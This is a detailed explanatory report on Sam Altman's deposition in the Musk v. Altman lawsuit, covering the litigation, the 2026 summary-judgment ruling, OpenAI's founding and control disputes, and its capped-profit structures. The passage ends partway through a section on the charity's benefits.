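# Sam Altman's 2025 deposition in Musk v. Altman and the excerpts filed in court

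## The lawsuit, the deposition and how parts of it became public

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit over whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, abandoned the charitable purpose for which its founders created it. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, brought it in the federal court for the Northern District of California (No. 4:24-cv-04722-YGR). He sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Greg Brockman, another co-founder; several OpenAI companies; and Microsoft. In 2025 Musk's lawyers questioned Altman under oath and on video. Excerpts from the transcript were filed in court and became public in January 2026.

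The case went to trial in April 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, an advisory jury (one whose verdict the judge may accept or reject) found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict.

### The parties, the money and the claims

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026) put Musk's donations at roughly $38 million, made up of quarterly gifts of $5 million during 2016 and 2017 and another $12.7 million for office rent, with the last payment on 14 September 2020. In its own motion, OpenAI (2025) reported about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from all donors between 2016 and 2020, so Musk would have given more than a quarter of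 the total.

All of this money went from Musk to OpenAI through intermediaries. The first was YC.org, which acted as a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project still waiting for its own exemption. Later the money came through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gives up the money permanently, takes the tax deduction immediately, and then advises the fund where to send it. OpenAI's lawyers based much of their defence on the use of these intermediaries.

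Musk sued twice, which explains some of the confusion over dates. He first sued in state court on 29 February 2024 and dropped that case on 11 June, the day before a hearing on the defendants' objection that it stated no valid claim. He then sued in federal court in August 2024. The federal suit grew to 26 claims, and the court dismissed about half of them on the pleadings. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases, with the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims in the second. On 9 October 2025 Musk gave up his claim that an implied contract existed and chose to pursue unjust enrichment instead.

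That left four first-phase claims against Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI companies. The central one was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is property that a donor gives for a stated charitable purpose and that the recipient must by law use that way. Musk maintained that his gifts carried two terms, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source. The constructive fraud claim rested on the same gifts and on a duty of loyalty that Musk said came with them. The fraud claim concerned assurances about the nonprofit structure that Altman and Brockman gave Musk in late 2017 and early 2018. The fourth claim was unjust enrichment, a demand for the return of a benefit that the recipient cannot fairly keep. Musk withdrew both fraud claims just before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki, but all four claims were still pending when the lawyers filed the deposition pages.

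### What a deposition is, and why only pages of it surface

A deposition is the questioning of a witness under oath before trial, without a judge in the room. A court reporter records the questions and answers. The witness's lawyer may object, but the witness must usually answer anyway, and the judge can rule on the objection later. Federal rules limit a deposition to one day of seven hours unless the parties agree to more time or the judge orders it. Because Altman is a defendant, Musk's side could use his answers at trial for any purpose, including impeachment, which means challenging a witness's credibility, for example by showing that the witness earlier gave a different answer under oath.

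The transcript does not go to the court automatically. A lawyer who argues that a fact is settled or in dispute has to cite specific evidence, and so attaches the pages with useful answers and leaves out the rest. The opponent can file other pages if the selection is misleading. Because lawyers choose the excerpts, a question that is missing from them may still have been asked.

Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party name an organisation as the witness and list the topics. The organisation picks a designee to speak for it, and the designee must prepare to testify about what the organisation knows, including matters outside his or her own experience. The answers bind the organisation and are not the designee's own account. Some of the most quoted testimony about OpenAI LP, the for-profit subsidiary formed in 2019, came from OpenAI's designee, including the statement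 that the cap on investors' profits was "north of $250 billion". It would be a mistake to attribute that figure to Altman's deposition, even though he ran the company.

### What is known about Altman's own session

The journalist Alex Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, dated the deposition to 2025 and listed Altman among the witnesses whose partial transcripts had become public. This report does not establish the exact day, the place, the length of the session, the name of the lawyer who asked the questions or the page numbers of the excerpts. In a version of the same article for The Verge, *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath (2026) reproduced several of Altman's answers but marked the exchanges only as question and answer.

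One of those exchanges suggests, but does not prove, that the deposition took place in the second half of 2025. The lawyer asked whether OpenAI was "currently" worth at least $500 billion, a valuation the company first reached in that period.

More details are available about Ilya Sutskever's deposition than about Altman's, and the two are easy to confuse. The cover page in *ilya sutskever deposition transcript*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says Sutskever was deposed in San Francisco on 1 October 2025, and the transcript shows Musk's lawyer Steven Molo speaking. The post does not establish the date, city or questioner for Altman's deposition.

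It is also unclear which side filed which pages of Altman's deposition. Musk's lawyers are more likely to have filed them, because they had to produce evidence to keep the claims alive. If OpenAI's lawyers wanted Altman's version before the judge, they could have submitted a written declaration, which is sworn but involves no questioning by an opposing lawyer. Altman had signed one earlier in the case. Ithildin's *Sam Altman*, an online dossier of court records, lists it as Dkt. 107-1, its entry number in the court's register. OpenAI's motion contains no visible citation of Altman's deposition, but this is weak evidence because long passages of the motion are blank and could conceal one.

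Heath's article also shows how statements can come to be attributed to the wrong source. It includes Altman's answers alongside testimony from former board members, old text messages and long extracts from a brief by Musk's lawyers. Heath labels each item, but people who quote a line can easily leave out its label. For instance, the lawyers' account of Altman's dealings with Microsoft is argument supported by documents, not something Altman conceded under questioning.

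### From sealed filings to public ones

Court papers in the United States are public unless a judge lets a party seal them, and sealing is hardest to justify when the papers concern a motion that could decide the case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, set out the test in *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006). The party that wants secrecy must give compelling reasons, backed by specific facts, that outweigh the public's interest in seeing the record. Trade secrets can qualify, but embarrassment or fear of further lawsuits is not enough on its own. For papers attached to a minor procedural motion, the party needs to show only good cause, which is a lower bar.

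A motion for summary judgment falls under the stricter test because it asks the judge to end a claim without trial on the ground that no material fact is in genuine dispute. Even so, the first public version of such a motion is often missing passages. The parties exchange documents in confidence while preparing the case, and a lawyer who files something the other side has marked confidential will usually file it under seal at first. The side that wants it kept secret then has to justify that.

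The OpenAI defendants filed their motion (Dkt. 327) on 17 October 2025. In the public copy, sentences about Musk's deposition are blank where his testimony should appear. In one, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Musk, "[f]ar from being duped", had repeatedly testified to something, but the text that follows is missing. Musk's lawyers filed an opposition (Dkt. 351) and a large set of exhibits attached to a declaration by Walter Hawes. The exhibits included transcript pages from several depositions, Brockman's private notes and emails among the founders.

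The unsealing came in early January. On Friday 16 January, Heath reported that thousands of pages had become public "last week", including parts of the depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, the former technology chief Mira Murati, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Four days later, *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (Swift, 2026) described Brockman's diary and his testimony about it as having emerged "in recent days". Neither journalist linked the release to a particular docket entry. Ithildin places one exhibit at Dkt. 379-95, but this is not a reliable guide to where Altman's pages were filed. The number would fit a second, more open filing of the same papers, but the dossier identifies the exhibit, a tax form, as number 24 of the Hawes declaration, and the judge used that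 number for Brockman's deposition.

Gonzalez Rogers heard the motions on 7 January. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026), she told the parties that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not turn into a for-profit company, but she did not formally rule at the hearing. She issued her written ruling on 15 January.

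In a footnote to that ruling, she also granted the parties' combined sealing requests (Dkt. 368 and 388), even though thousands of pages had just become public. The requests she granted probably covered material other than those pages. Before a judge rules on sealing, parties have often dropped the requests they don't care to defend and filed those papers openly, leaving only the rest to be decided. This explanation is an inference from ordinary practice, as the footnote is only a few lines long. She did say that many of the requests covered information "not relevant to the motions before the Court". The public has a weaker claim to see passages that played no part in a decision, because they reveal little about how the judge reached it. She added that she would consider the matter afresh if the parties used the same documents as trial exhibits. More pages of Altman's transcript may therefore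 have been in the file in January but still hidden from the public.

### The ruling of 15 January 2026

Gonzalez Rogers denied summary judgment on all four claims against the OpenAI defendants. On a summary judgment motion, a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing it, here Musk, and ask only whether there is something for a jury to decide.

Much of the ruling concerns whether Musk had the right to sue. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had lost any legal interest in the money when he gave it to the intermediaries. They relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that a donor could not sue over the fees charged by his donor-advised fund. The judge thought they read the case too broadly, because Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received the gift, and his claim arose from his right to advise the funds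 to give to OpenAI, which he had kept and used. She wrote that a contrary rule would weaken the enforcement of "a large swath of charitable trusts". She also rejected the argument that California law bars a donor from enforcing a charitable trust unless he kept a right to get the property back.

The next dispute was whether Musk's donations had created a trust. An outright gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one, and OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had made only gifts of that kind. Gonzalez Rogers replied that a donation to a hospital for medical research does create a trust, even though the hospital already does research. She cited Musk's deposition as evidence of the two terms he said he had attached. A plaintiff's testimony about his own conditions is not strong proof, but it was enough to create a dispute for trial. The constructive fraud claim survived along with the trust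 claim.

On the fraud claim, the judge relied on assurances Altman and Brockman gave in 2017 and on Brockman's private notes, which she said "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive. She found only that a jury could read the notes that way, but Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless.

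Whether Musk had sued in time turned out to matter most. Fraud claims in California expire after three years, so Musk's would fail if he discovered the alleged fraud, or should have, before August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to his testimony that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and to the documents about OpenAI LP that Altman sent him in 2018 and 2019. Musk replied that the change had been gradual and that he learned its true extent only in 2023. The unjust enrichment claim raised the same problem, with a two-year limit. Gonzalez Rogers left the question of timing to the jury. She dismissed two of the three claims against Microsoft and kept the one alleging that it had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors.

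The judge did not cite Altman's deposition in her reasoning for any ruling. She cited transcripts of Musk, Brockman, Nadella, Musk's associate Jared Birchall and the Rule 30(b)(6) designees of OpenAI and Microsoft. For Altman, she cited things he wrote at the time: emails to Musk, a term sheet, a draft announcement and plans he shared with Microsoft. She may well have had his testimony, since the Hawes exhibits run to at least number 69 and she cited fewer than half of them.

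The omission is less surprising given that Altman was one of the parties asking for judgment. His denial could not have won the motion while documents suggested otherwise, because weighing a witness against documents is the jury's job. Heath quotes the judge as saying at the hearing that the case was partly about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify". When the excerpts of his sworn testimony became public, no judge had yet credited or rejected them.

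## What Altman said about the founding and Musk's role, 2015 to 2018

Three of Altman's deposition answers about OpenAI's early years appear in a list of "standout quotes" at the end of Heath's column for The Verge. Heath printed the lawyer's questions for other answers, but not for these. He summarised the subject of two and gave no context for the third. Much of the missing context has to come from Altman's emails and the founding papers.

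### Why Altman wanted OpenAI, and why as a nonprofit

Altman was asked why he wanted to join OpenAI, according to Heath's summary of the question. He said he thought it would be "one of the coolest things that humanity could ever build". He called himself "a sci-fi nerd" who read a lot of books and watched a lot of science fiction, and said he had expected "it" to help humanity prosper. "It" presumably means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that equals or surpasses human intelligence.

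That answer leaves out danger, which Altman had stressed in 2015. That June he emailed Musk a five-part plan for a laboratory. The email is one of the trial exhibits summarised in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The lab would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman thought was the safest course. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide hard cases about how to use it. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman then ran, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

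The science-fiction answer does not contradict the plan. Altman may have talked about safety a few lines later, or the lawyer may not have asked about it.

Heath's column contains no answer from Altman on why the founders chose a nonprofit, but Altman gave a reason in his December 2015 draft of the launch announcement. He wrote that "because we don't have any financial obligations", the lab could concentrate on benefiting people and spreading the technology widely. Musk wavered over the structure in November 2015. In one email he wanted an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity. In another he thought a "standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", an ordinary company beside a charity, would probably be better.

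The founders filed the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation in Delaware in December 2015. The certificate, as quoted in OpenAI's summary-judgment motion, said the corporation would fund AI research and "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In April 2020 OpenAI replaced the open-source language with a looser commitment to "distribute" the technology and added the purpose of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Only the earlier wording could have guided Musk when he began giving. The Verge's list gives the 2020 wording under the December 2015 date.

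Even that wording is looser than Musk's case required, because "when applicable" gave the founders considerable discretion. Musk knew early on that they might use it. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to him that it would make sense to become "less open" as they got closer to building AI, and Musk answered, "Yup." At trial Musk acknowledged that no contract governed his donations and said he had relied on the founding mission and the corporate charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he told the jury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy repeated in her closing argument that his gifts were unrestricted, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

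Heath published no deposition answer about what the founders promised donors. At trial, according to The Mendocino Voice, Altman said that neither he nor the other founders promised Musk they would never pursue a for-profit subsidiary.

### Recruiting, money and video games

Altman estimated that he spends, and has spent "all the way through", "about a quarter of my time recruiting for OpenAI". This seems to include the years before 2019, when he became chief executive. Heath's column does not give the question Altman was answering, and it has no record of hours to check his estimate against over that period of roughly a decade.

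Musk wrote in December 2015 that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract talent. At trial he said he had come up with the idea and the name, "recruited the key people" and provided all the initial funding, according to The Verge's live blog by Robertson (2026). The exhibits support some of this. Musk asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early supercomputer on OpenAI's behalf, and the launch announcement stayed close to his draft. His claim to the name is more doubtful, since his first suggestion in the November 2015 emails was "Freemind". He also claimed the idea, but the June 2015 plan was Altman's.

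Altman's best-known answer about Musk was "I mean, he played a lot of video games." Heath describes it as a response to questioning about Musk's involvement in the early days, but the column omits the question itself and anything Altman said next. Altman may have been joking, complaining about how Musk spent his time, or answering a narrower question about OpenAI's work on games, which in 2017 included software that beat top players at a restricted version of Dota 2. Without the rest of the exchange, the line is weak evidence of what Altman thought Musk contributed. In a February 2023 email, which Heath also reproduced, Altman told Musk, "i dont think openai would have happened without you".

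Musk's own emails suggest that he gave OpenAI limited attention. In July 2016 he told Jared Birchall, who managed his money, that he had "very little bandwidth to think about the company". He also took people from OpenAI, including the researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom he hired for Tesla in June 2017, writing that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me".

In early 2016 Musk agreed to give OpenAI $20 million a year for three years, or $60 million in all, but he eventually gave $38 million. OpenAI (2025) alleged in its counterclaims that he had pledged $1 billion, the sum the founders announced in December 2015 as the combined commitment of all the donors. Musk has also overstated the amount, writing on social media in March 2023 that he had donated about $100 million. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed him on the figure at trial, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over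 His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk's share of the early funding was nevertheless large. In notes from November 2017, Brockman recorded Musk complaining that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions".

### The quarrel over control in 2017

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. In December 2016 Musk had told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". The founders could not agree on who would control a for-profit company.

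Brockman took notes of a call that September in which Musk asked how to move from the nonprofit to something that was an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also a "B-corp or C-corp". By B-corp they meant a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Musk's lawyers quoted the philanthropic part in their brief. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a post published the day after the summary-judgment ruling, added the rest. The fuller passage helps OpenAI because it describes Musk planning a for-profit himself, although he added that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". According to the notes, he also said he had never heard of a B-corp "until sam brought it up", which makes it harder to present the for-profit as Musk's idea.

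The exhibits on the plan include a certificate for an OpenAI public benefit corporation, dated 15 September 2017, which OpenAI says Musk created. A proposed division of the shares gave Musk 51.2 per cent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 per cent each. Sutskever proposed giving Musk three board seats and the others one each, but Musk wanted four. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly.

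Altman's sworn account of these talks comes from the trial. He testified that Musk first asked for 90 per cent of the equity (Hairsine, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, 2026). He also told jurors that he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's insistence on complete control, and that Musk would not sign a contract making it temporary (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Musk testified that his majority stake and board seats would have been diluted over time (PBS, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*). Musk's 2017 emails support his testimony about what he intended, but they do not show that he was willing to be bound by it.

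Brockman and Sutskever wrote in a joint email to Musk and Altman that they feared the proposed structure would let Musk end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

Musk answered on 20 September 2017, telling them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding them until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman wrote the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

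Gonzalez Rogers presented that sentence as a reply to Musk, while The Verge lists it as a reply to Brockman and Sutskever's joint email. Musk was on the thread and would have seen it either way, but it looks less like an acceptance of his terms if Altman was answering Brockman and Sutskever.

Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as his go-between with OpenAI, also wrote to him. She reported that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit" but had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, and planned to take ten days away to think about whether he wanted to keep working with them. She wrote that Brockman and Sutskever were also willing to stay with the nonprofit, but knew they would have to guarantee that they would not leave to do something else. Musk therefore knew he did not yet have the commitment he had demanded.

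### A false promise or a present feeling

Heath's column contains no deposition answer from Altman about this exchange. The closest sworn testimony is his general denial at trial that the founders made any such promise. The best evidence of what Altman was thinking in 2017 is Brockman's private notes.

Musk reads Brockman's notes as proof that the September assurances were false. On 6 November, after a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp" and that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Further on, he predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Meanwhile, Brockman and Sutskever met Musk and told him they wanted to raise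 money for the nonprofit.

OpenAI's lawyers argued in reply that fraud requires a knowingly false statement of fact, and in their motion they called the September messages "at best, expressions of present feeling". In its January post, the company interprets the notes differently. It says Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time and signing a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff. By this account, Brockman was explaining to himself in the notes why they should not accept those terms and then break them.

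The explanation fits the sentence about a lie well, since that sentence describes something Brockman had decided not to say, but it fits the prediction that Musk would "correctly" call them dishonest less well. Neither sentence reveals much about Altman. According to the same notes, he told the other two that he would prefer to keep Musk involved and that his own views were "weakly held". If they were not going to be happy with the nonprofit, he said, "let's figure out the b-corp".

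That was less than seven weeks after the enthusiastic email. If Brockman recorded him accurately, Altman could have meant what he wrote in September and still been ready to drop the structure to keep his colleagues. He also had a practical reason to like the nonprofit at the time, because Zilis reported him as saying that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. These points make it harder to prove that Altman deliberately lied, but his email was still not a candid answer, because Musk had asked for a firm commitment and Altman only expressed enthusiasm.

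The timing of the money also weakens the fraud theory. Birchall held back the quarterly $5 million in August 2017, with Musk's approval, a month before Altman's email. By Birchall's count, Musk had given $31.4 million in 2016 and 2017. That doesn't quite match the judge's figures, which put the rent Musk paid after leaving the board at just under $10 million, but on either count Musk had given most of the money before the assurances. Altman testified at trial that Musk cut off the quarterly gifts after he did not get his way. According to the August email, the gifts stopped earlier, while the founders were still negotiating, although the argument over control had begun by then. Because the fraud claims were withdrawn, the jury never had to decide between the two readings.

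### Musk leaves the board

OpenAI says that after the talks failed, Musk began pressing for a merger with Tesla. His emails from early 2018 support this. Karpathy, by then at Tesla, suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Musk forwarded the message to Brockman and Sutskever, said Karpathy was right and called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". Gonzalez Rogers's order attributes the "cash cow" phrase to Musk. At trial, Altman described Musk's attempts to have Tesla absorb OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). In his deposition, he had been unsure whether Musk had tried to do this, according to a paraphrase by The Verge's reporter Elizabeth Lopatto (2026). Musk's lawyer later confronted him in court with the difference.

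The last disagreement was over fundraising. OpenAI's leaders had considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public. The company says Musk agreed to it in mid-January 2018. By the end of the month he had rejected it and told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wrote that unless they fixed things, his involvement would fall to almost nothing.

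Musk resigned on 20 February. According to OpenAI's motion, his resignation took effect the next day. His co-founders had talked about removing him, but Brockman testified at trial that he and Sutskever decided against it, as Lopatto (2026) reported in another part of the live blog.

*The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) notes that Musk attributed his departure to a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI. OpenAI says he left because he did not believe it could raise enough money and because he wanted to build AGI at Tesla. At trial, Musk said he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI's leadership.

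His emails from 2018 are closer to OpenAI's version. In November he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video-game company Valve, that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI could muster the resources" to counter Google, and had decided to try through Tesla instead. He did not complain of a broken promise in that email. OpenAI's post also simplifies the story by linking his departure to his giving the company a "0% chance of success", an estimate he made in an email from December 2018, ten months after he resigned.

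When he left, Musk agreed to keep donating and advising. He also told Zilis to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI while he tried to move three or four of its people to Tesla. He was still paying OpenAI's rent that August, when Altman sent him the term sheet for a for-profit company.

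## What Altman said about the for-profit companies and his own investments, 2018 to 2025

On 31 August 2018 Altman sent Musk a four-page draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that did not yet exist. Over the next seven years OpenAI's business took three legal forms: OpenAI LP, a chain of holding companies and a public benefit corporation. Altman's published deposition answers about the for-profit business cover what it was worth and which companies he had invested in did business with it. His reported answers about why OpenAI needed investors, what Musk knew and what happened to the charity come from the trial.

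### Who controlled each company

Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) dates the formation of OpenAI LP to 19 September 2018, less than three weeks after the term sheet. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business and limited partners put in money. OpenAI LP's general partner was OpenAI GP, a company the nonprofit controlled.

OpenAI announced the partnership on 11 March 2019, with Altman as chief executive. OpenAI's designee later testified under Rule 30(b)(6) that the nonprofit had moved all its employees to the for-profit side, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed by then. The complaint dates the intellectual property transfers to 2019 and 2020. The nonprofit kept control and a claim on any profits left after investors had received their maximum.

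Its control had limits. The partnership agreement required a majority of the limited partners to approve "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. Votes depended on how much each partner had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it had a veto.

In February 2022 Altman sent Microsoft plans for a new structure. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from "formal control" to reduce "private benefit risk", the danger that a charity breaks tax law by serving private interests. The restructuring that followed did not remove that control. In January 2023 OpenAI Global, LLC replaced OpenAI LP as the company in which investors held stakes. According to the complaint, OpenAI Global's two members were Microsoft and OAI Corporation, which belonged to another holding company whose members included individuals. OpenAI LP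 became OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which employed most of the staff. The complaint describes OpenAI GP as the manager of both companies, which left the nonprofit in charge.

The PBC, OpenAI Group, followed on 28 October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it can issue ordinary shares with no limit on returns and remains under the control of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI also describes the foundation as controlling the company. GeekWire instead calls the nonprofit a minority shareholder in a company "it had once controlled". The foundation does hold a minority stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026, or 26 per cent of a $500 billion company, but a minority shareholder can still control a company if it has the right to choose the directors.

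Microsoft had to agree to the change. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified in a deposition that Microsoft's 2019 approval rights covered the conversion, but also said the company had "zero voting rights". State officials also had power over the deal. California's attorney general said he had won concessions to ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose, and OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said the company had made several changes after talks with California and Delaware, as Fortune (2025) reported.

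### How the profit caps worked

Under the capped structure, an investor could receive profits only up to a fixed multiple of the investment, whereas an ordinary shareholder's gains have no upper limit. Once all the investors had reached their caps, any further profits would go to the nonprofit. The cap would reduce an investor's profits only if the company did extremely well.

Microsoft's terms appear in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*:

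| Agreement | Investment | Most Microsoft could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 times |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 times |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 times at first |

Together these come to $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion investment. The 2023 limit was due to rise by 20 per cent a year from January 2025. If the increases compound, it would rise from $60 billion to $72 billion in 2025, $86.4 billion in 2026, and more than $370 billion after ten increases.

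Those limits applied to Microsoft alone. OpenAI's designee put the partnership's overall cap at "north of $250 billion", and Musk's lawyers put the total owed to outside investors under the 2023 terms at $261 billion. In November 2018, after a dinner with Altman, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Nadella that returns were "capped at $500B", according to a brief by Musk's lawyers. A heading in Heath's column mistakenly applies that figure to Microsoft's first $1 billion. The brief quoted under the heading gives Microsoft's own cap as 2,000 per cent of its investment, or $20 billion.

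Musk's side called the caps "illusory" because the nonprofit would receive little until OpenAI had an enormous success. His lawyers wrote that under the 2023 terms, Microsoft would get 49 per cent of the profits and the nonprofit 2 per cent until the outside investors had been paid. If the other 98 per cent all counted towards the $261 billion, OpenAI would have to distribute about $266 billion before the nonprofit's share rose, and the nonprofit would have received about $5.3 billion of that.

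Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had a similar opinion of the 2019 terms. In an email that July she wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". This is good evidence for Musk, because Hood was writing privately about terms that favoured her own company. But a high multiple was easier to justify in 2019, when OpenAI had little revenue and an investor could easily lose everything. The lower multiples in 2021 and 2023 fit that explanation, but the annual 20 per cent increase does not, because it raised the cap without any new investment.

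OpenAI's lawyers replied mainly that Musk had accepted capped profits in principle. At trial, William Savitt reminded him of his earlier testimony that a for-profit arm did not violate the agreements to keep OpenAI a nonprofit as long as investors' profits were capped. "It depends on how high the cap is," Musk answered, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). If the cap was "super high", he said, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point". In his complaint, Musk had already conceded that there was "little concern" with using a for-profit company to raise money for a charity, and called the issue "one of degree". On that view, the case against the caps depends on what multiple would have been acceptable, and a reasonable investor and a reasonable donor could disagree widely about that.

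The PBC removed the caps entirely. At trial, Musk's team treated this 2025 recapitalisation as the core of the alleged breach, Lopatto and Lawler (2026) reported, even though it happened 14 months after he filed the federal suit. OpenAI wanted the jury to hear what the attorney general had concluded about it. "We're in mud," said Gonzalez Rogers, who had told Musk's lawyers not to go into the details.

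### Why OpenAI wanted investors, and what Musk knew

Altman testified at trial that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to build safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He said he and Brockman had raised about $50 million from charitable donors, but the mission needed hundreds of millions and then billions, The Mendocino Voice reported. Even with Musk's $38 million added, the total is about $88 million, well below the $133.2 million in OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 to 2020. Altman may have been counting only what the two of them raised, or only the early years.

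Altman's main point holds on either figure. In November 2017 Brockman's notes put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at up to $150 million, more than the charity received from all its donors in five years. Musk was just as doubtful about donations. According to the same notes, when his co-founders spoke of raising $10 billion, he told them that "no one's gonna give you this amount of money". Brockman did add that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster", which makes the need look less urgent. Evidence that donations were too small also does not prove Altman's stronger claim that a for-profit structure was the *only* solution, let alone one with caps this high.

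Altman testified that after Musk left the board in February 2018, the remaining directors approved the for-profit subsidiary and offering equity to investors. Lopatto reported from the courtroom that Altman said Musk raised no objection but declined to invest because he had decided to back only start-ups he controlled.

The documents support Altman's account that Musk did not object. Musk did not reply to the August 2018 term sheet, and he admitted at trial, "I didn't read the whole document," according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. When Savitt asked him to identify any objection he had made in 2018 or 2019, Musk repeated that he was fine with a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm.

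On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. He wrote that OpenAI had created the capped-profit company and raised a first round led by "Reid and Vinod", presumably the investors Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla. He added that all the investors were clear that "they should never expect a profit". Musk did not answer that message either. Five days later, after press reports about OpenAI LP, Musk asked Altman to say explicitly that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI".

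Musk's complaint describes that request as a sign of "evident displeasure". Musk could equally have had no objection to the company but not wanted people to think he would profit from it. The request proves that he knew the for-profit arm existed, which became important when the jury considered whether he had sued too late.

Musk may have known much less about the terms. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that no evidence suggested Altman had told Musk the specifics of the cap or told him that substantially all of the nonprofit's assets had moved. Microsoft learned more. Scott testified at trial that Altman described the capped structure to him over dinner and that he found it "surprising and interesting", GeekWire reported. If the lawyers' brief is right about the $500 billion figure, Scott knew it about four months before Altman sent Musk the draft saying that investors should never expect a profit.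 That sentence may have been a fair warning about risk, but it would have given Musk little idea of how much investors could make. According to the same brief, OpenAI also agreed, at Microsoft's request, to leave the 2,000 per cent return out of its announcement of the 2019 deal.

Scott had worried about the donors even earlier. In March 2018, responding to a proposal for a commercial venture in AI training hardware and services, he wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Because he was asking about that proposal, his email is weak evidence of what donors knew about OpenAI LP, whose term sheet Musk received five months later.

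### What the charity got, and the $500 billion valuation

Altman told the jury that it was "difficult to even wrap my head around" Musk's accusation that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to steal a charity. In their brief, Musk's lawyers quote Altman explaining how the charity would benefit if returns ever reached $500 billion: "the balance over that goes directly to the 501(c)3". Heath reproduces the passage without its citation, so the words could come from an email or from testimony.

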